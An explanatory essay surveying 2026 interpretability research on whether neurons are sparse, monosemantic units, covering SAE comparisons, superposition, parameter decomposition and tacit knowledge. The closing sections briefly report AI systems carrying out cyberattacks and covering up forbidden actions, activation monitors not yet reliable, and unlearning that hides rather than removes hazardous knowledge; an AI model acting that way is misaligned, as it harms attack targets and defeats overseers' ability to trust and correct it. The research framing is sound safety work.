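In Marks and colleagues' study of verb choice, about 1,500 neurons accounted for half of the model's performance, while fewer than 100 latents and error terms accounted for most of it. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) attribute much of this kind of gap to earlier work treating the entries of the MLP layer's output as neurons, instead of the activations aᵢ. If a single neuron is active at strength 2 and its vector is (0.3, −0.5, 0.8), the output is (0.6, −1.0, 1.6). One active neuron has changed every entry, and a real model's output has hundreds or thousands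 of entries.

Arora and colleagues repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B with four kinds of sentence. Circuits built from activations were about 100 times smaller than those built from MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than those built from SAE latents. They closed this gap by changing how they estimated each unit's effect. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages gradients at several points between two inputs and can be noisy in deep models. Their method, RelP, holds parts of the nonlinear operations fixed at their values for the current input, so it needs only one gradient.

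With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness, and removing those neurons almost eliminated the model's preference for the correct verb. Arora and colleagues ran these final checks on the original model, so errors in the approximation couldn't inflate the scores. They also let the SAE circuits include reconstruction errors, which favors the SAEs. For this task, the earlier advantage of SAE latents came mostly from how they were compared with neurons. Results from two Gemma 2 models supported this conclusion.

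Verb agreement is a simple task, but neurons also worked on questions that require identifying a city's state and then naming that state's capital. Small groups of neurons represented the intermediate steps, and steering them changed the answer.

### Three ways neurons could have failed

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) describe three results that would have counted against neurons as a unit of analysis. Individual neurons might rarely have had an identifiable role, which would have made groups, directions or manifolds the meaningful units. A neuron's extreme values might have occurred on inputs too varied for any short description. Or the descriptions might have been too vague to predict when, and how strongly, a neuron is active.

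They tested these possibilities on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' activations on each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. If the original loss were 2.0 nats, it would rise to about 2.06. Under the earlier assumption that ten times more compute lowers the loss by 0.25 nats, this is like training the model with about 59 percent of the compute. Gao and colleagues' SAE degraded GPT-4 far more than that at a single layer, although the models and the kinds of replacement differ too much for a direct comparison.

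Some of this sparsity may come from the design of the neuron. If activations followed a normal distribution, the strongest 7.8 percent would hold about 38 percent of their total squared size. But the neuron's formula multiplies two dot products, and the product of two random numbers is often close to zero and occasionally large. If the dot products are independent draws from a normal distribution, and a ReLU replaces the SiLU, the strongest 7.8 percent hold about 79 percent without any training. Sparse activations alone are therefore weak evidence that training produced meaningful units. This calculation doesn't show that the neuron's design accounts for the whole result, because squared size isn't the same as effect on the loss.

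### How many neurons does a token need?

The sparsity figure also depends on the model and on which neurons the test counts. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to stay within the same 2.9 percent rise in loss. Six were mixture-of-experts models, and the other 17 were dense models, which use all their neurons on every token. In every dense family, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent as the total number of neurons grew 36-fold.

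| Dense family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Goodfire's test kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts, or 7.8 percent. It also kept every neuron in a shared expert that processes every token. inneratom-ai calculates that Goodfire's rule keeps about 18 percent of the active neurons when that expert is included. Ranking all the neurons together would lower this to 12 percent for the same loss. The 7.8 percent figure therefore somewhat understates the share of neurons kept, but most of the active neurons are still removed.

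The rising counts matter more for explaining everything a model does with a token than for deciding whether neurons are the right unit, because a larger model presumably does more with each token. The test is also stricter for better models, since a fixed percentage of a lower loss is a smaller absolute rise.

Llama needs only about 200 neurons to choose a verb, while Gemma's largest model needs 286,000 for a token, but the two tests treat the neurons outside the circuit differently. Arora and colleagues set them to their averages over similar sentences, which preserves whatever those sentences have in common, so the circuit has to supply only the difference between singular and plural. The other test sets them to zero, so the remaining neurons must supply everything needed to produce the token.

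The critics also tested whether experts' neurons are selective. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons activated most strongly on few distinct tokens. But when the critics replaced the router's grouping of the tokens with ordinary clustering, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity therefore came from sorting the tokens into groups. The critics haven't run this check on the Qwen model that Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

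### One job or several?

Tigges and colleagues studied what a neuron does by tracing which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. They then grouped the neuron's activations into "modes", sets of activations in which it interacts with other parts of the network in similar ways. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for the vast majority of their effect. One neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

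Tigges and colleagues also used random directions as baselines. These can show whether neurons are special among all possible directions, but not whether neurons are better than SAE latents, which are also far from random.

Counting modes requires deciding how weak an activation can be and still matter. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect above the 97th percentile of their activations or below the 3rd, where descriptions of the neurons are also most precise. Cammarata's informal October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, gives a similar estimate for Qwen3-32B. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related ones, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

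Cammarata warns that these percentages change with the threshold. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so including its weak activations makes its job look broader. An automated tool also wrongly labelled this neuron as having "unrelated jobs", because it used only earlier text and missed that the neuron was predicting the word "boat". Counting closely related idioms in two languages as one job or two is also a choice. The 90 percent figure is therefore better evidence that most neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures than that nine in ten have exactly one meaning. The group behind the 23-model study plans a labelling test of this claim.

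Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, study neurons through their outputs. A neuron writes along the same vector whatever activates it, so inputs that look unrelated may call for the same output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and also when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John.

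In about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This doesn't mean that 99 percent of neurons have one meaning, since a neuron could contribute unrelated concepts on different inputs without ever contributing them together. But the result counts against a common worry about polysemantic neurons, that each activation passes several unrelated concepts to later layers.

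Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This helps answer another old objection to neurons, that each layer might represent a concept differently. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that the neurons involved mostly represent concepts related to the fact.

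### Can descriptions predict what a neuron will do?

Goodfire used AI agents to run experiments on neurons and describe them in plain language. Another model then used each description to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95 percent of the time when the alternatives were random texts.

Random text is an easy comparison because a description such as "Colorado" will separate passages about Colorado from almost anything else, even if the neuron is really responding to mountains. Accurate predictions can also include many false alarms when a neuron is rarely active. If it is active in 1 percent of passages, and the predictions are right 95 percent of the time for both active and inactive passages, then out of 10,000 passages the model will correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495. Only 16 percent of its positive predictions will be right. Another reason for caution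 is that Heap and colleagues found that SAE latents from random networks could also have accurate descriptions.

A description that only names a topic is less likely to pass two further tests. In the first, the description had to predict the neuron's strong activations token by token, and Tigges and colleagues replaced the real values with the predicted ones. This repaired 73 percent of the damage from removing the neuron, where 100 percent is the most the test could have repaired. In the second, a model given the description wrote new texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of ten billion tokens. A description that only summarised known examples would be unlikely to lead to such texts.

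testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that the choice of texts still matters a great deal. Safety researchers want to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and a description that works on ordinary documents may fail there. The suggested tests include jailbreaks, nonsense, system prompts, strange tokens that make models misbehave and patterns that the model must learn from the prompt itself. The essay also proposes a simple baseline: does the description predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does? The living-room latent, which didn't respond to French, shows why such tests are needed, and a neuron could have the same kind of gap.

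### Was the evidence for superposition misread?

Cammarata defends neurons as the unit of analysis and argues that the classic evidence against them was a mistake. *Zoom In* presented a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah, who found the circuit in 2019, thought the network was storing the car feature this way to recover it later. Recovery requires a later neuron that reads the combination of dog neurons. Cammarata now reports that no neuron does this, and knows of no other published circuit with the required structure.

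Many neurons in InceptionV1's last layer also seemed to be arbitrary mixtures of features. When Cammarata retrained the model with later architectural improvements but the same size and data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. So a shortage of neurons had not made the mixtures unavoidable.

Comparing networks of different sizes is an even more relevant test. If networks pack unrelated concepts together when they run out of neurons, smaller networks should have more neurons that mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata compared networks across a 300-fold range in size and found that the smaller ones instead had neurons that covered broader concepts. In a small network, one neuron covered many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate neurons for specific kinds. The toy networks that Elhage and colleagues trained couldn't have learned this solution, because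 their artificial features had no meanings, so no two were more closely related than any others.

For the mixtures that remain, Cammarata proposes "recursive generalisation", in which a neuron's meaning grows in steps. A neuron for the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This explanation could become too flexible, since a determined reader can find a chain of associations between almost any two things. Watching a neuron during training helps test it, because the intermediate meanings should appear in the right order. Cammarata reports seeing this happen. Another test would be to mix examples from different neurons and see how often people find equally convincing chains.

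Polysemantic neurons and superposition are also different, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out in its title. Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores two features along (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, but the features are perpendicular and don't outnumber the dimensions, so they are not in superposition. Rotating the axes would give each feature its own neuron. Conversely, a network could have one clear meaning for each neuron and still use superposition in the residual stream.

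### Superposition in one place but not another

In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects well-trained transformers to use superposition in the residual stream but not in their MLP neurons. This applies to models close to full capacity, since a network with room to spare has no need for compression. The claim rests partly on how much each part has to hold. The residual stream must carry information between all the layers, while the neurons of one layer hold only what that layer is computing. Yet each MLP layer in GPT-2 Small has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

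Noise is another reason to doubt that neurons share features. Neurons already have to filter out interference between features in the residual stream. They can do this partly by staying inactive until their input passes a threshold. Sharing features would add more interference, and Linsefors doubts that correcting the resulting errors would be worthwhile for the network.

Not everyone at Anthropic agrees with this view of neurons. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still describe neurons as polysemantic, with each activation contributing to several features. They also identify a problem that would remain even if each neuron represented only one feature. Researchers can calculate a weight for how strongly one neuron affects another in a later layer by taking the dot product of the direction the first writes and the direction the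 second reads. But with thousands of directions in a few hundred dimensions, almost every pair overlaps somewhat. Even two neurons that are never active together can have a large weight between them, which suggests a connection that the network never uses.

Turner and colleagues call connections interference weights when they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They study them in a one-layer transformer by measuring how much each weight changes the output and whether the change helps. So even if we knew what every neuron meant, we couldn't read the network like a computer program without finding out which of its connections matter.

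### Pieces of the weights

Parameter decomposition takes its units from the weights instead of the activations. It splits a weight matrix W into simple pieces, each of which reads the input along one direction vⱼ and writes the result along another direction uⱼ:

Wx = (v₁·x)u₁ + (v₂·x)u₂ + … + (vₘ·x)uₘ.

Any matrix can be split like this, usually in infinitely many ways. The method looks for pieces that add up to the original weights, such that for each input, removing all but a few leaves the output almost unchanged.

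Splitting the weights should avoid one mistake SAEs can make. In the earlier example of the "red" neurons, an SAE might learn a "red" direction because it is trained only on activations. But if no weight in the network adds those neurons up, there is no reason to include a piece for "red" when splitting the weights.

Linsefors's last argument against superposition in neurons is that VPD, a recent method of this kind, found fewer live pieces in the MLP layers than there were neurons. If the pieces correspond to a layer's separate computations, the layer has enough neurons that the computations don't need to share them. But the number of pieces depends on the tool, just as the number of latents does. A method that merged several small computations into one piece could also find fewer pieces than neurons. Testing VPD on a network with a known number of computations in superposition would show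 how often it merges them.

Parameter decomposition also has difficulty with curves. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that compare a character count with a line width by rotating a curve. As a simple example, a weight matrix that rotates a plane by 90 degrees maps (x₁, x₂) to (−x₂, x₁). We can split it into one piece that reads along (1, 0) and writes along (0, 1), and another that reads along (0, 1) and writes along (−1, 0). Turning both reading directions and both writing directions by 45 degrees gives two different pieces with the same sum. A point that uses both pieces in the first split may need only one in the second. No split is best for every point on a circle, so the natural unit is the whole rotation. Parameter decomposition can allow for this by grouping pieces, but researchers then have to decide which pieces belong together, as they do with latents on a manifold.

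### Knowledge without a unit

Neurons, latents and pieces of weights are all candidates for the parts that make up a network's knowledge, but some knowledge may have no dedicated part. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith takes this idea, called tacit representation, from Dennett, who attacked the assumption that there is no computation without representation.

Dennett makes a regress argument. Suppose we explain how a player chooses a chess move by saying that they consult a board in their mind. We then have to explain how they choose a move on the mental board. A second mental board would raise the same question, so at some point the explanation must reach a process that does the right thing without consulting another board. The player may well have a mental board, but the knowledge of how to use it can't all be stored on further boards.

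Smith applies this to the way a knight moves. A network could look up a stored rule, or it could produce legal moves through a collection of circuits and habits, with no feature for the rule. One reader of the essay wondered whether someone could build a toy model in which something is represented only tacitly, and the knight makes a simple one. A network could have 64 neurons, one for each square on an empty board. Each neuron is active when the knight is on its square and outputs the squares the knight can reach from there. A person could label every neuron correctly, and together the labels would account for all 336 possible moves, but none would include the rule that a knight goes two squares in one direction and one to the side. The rule is the same on every input, so no activation varies with it.

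An experiment could distinguish this network from one that applies a stored rule. In this network, removing one of the 64 neurons would spoil only the moves from one square. In the other, changing the part that holds the rule should alter the moves from every square in the same way. So if a network represents knowledge tacitly, no small intervention should change that knowledge as a whole. Shone and Dunlap's finding that facts usually depend on many neurons gives this prediction some support, although those neurons mostly had meanings related to the fact.

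A defender of the feature-based picture can reply that the rule was never one of the network's variables, so the picture doesn't require a direction for it. This reply is fair and saves even the strong version, but it means that a complete list of features need not include everything the network knows or is disposed to do. Smith gives the example of bacteria, which behave much as if they were trying to maximise their reproductive success without representing that goal anywhere. A network could pursue a goal in the same way, and someone who checked all its features, or all its neurons, would not find the goal.

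Smith grants that finding a literal tree search like AlphaZero's inside a language model's weights would be fairly surprising. The argument shows that tacit knowledge is possible, but doesn't establish how much of a language model's knowledge is tacit. It also suggests that researchers sometimes stop too early even when they find a feature. Knowing that a network has a feature for Arabic doesn't explain how it recognises Arabic, which it might do from the alphabet alone or from grammar as well.

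### A change of priorities

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to fully explain a network by breaking it into parts, partly because a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. The team now favours work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes models at other levels of abstraction (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

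Most of the stated reasons, however, are about urgency. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their outputs may catch less misbehaviour. Researchers therefore need ways to inspect the activations directly. AI systems have also carried out cyberattacks on real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the team increasingly has to investigate why. Lindsey reports more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

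A year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which includes Smith, had described a similar move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solution would directly help make advanced AI safe. Two of the teams that invested most in SAEs now expect more from other work, which is some evidence of the approach's practical limits. Their decisions don't refute the feature-based picture, because a correct list of features could still be too long, or take too much work to compile, to be worth having.

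Neurons can also be useful by this more practical standard. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons for safety tasks by what activates them and what they add to the output, without training anything new. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did, whereas SAE latents had scored badly at steering in AxBench. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, and helped show that most of the tested methods for making a model forget hazardous knowledge seem to hide it instead.
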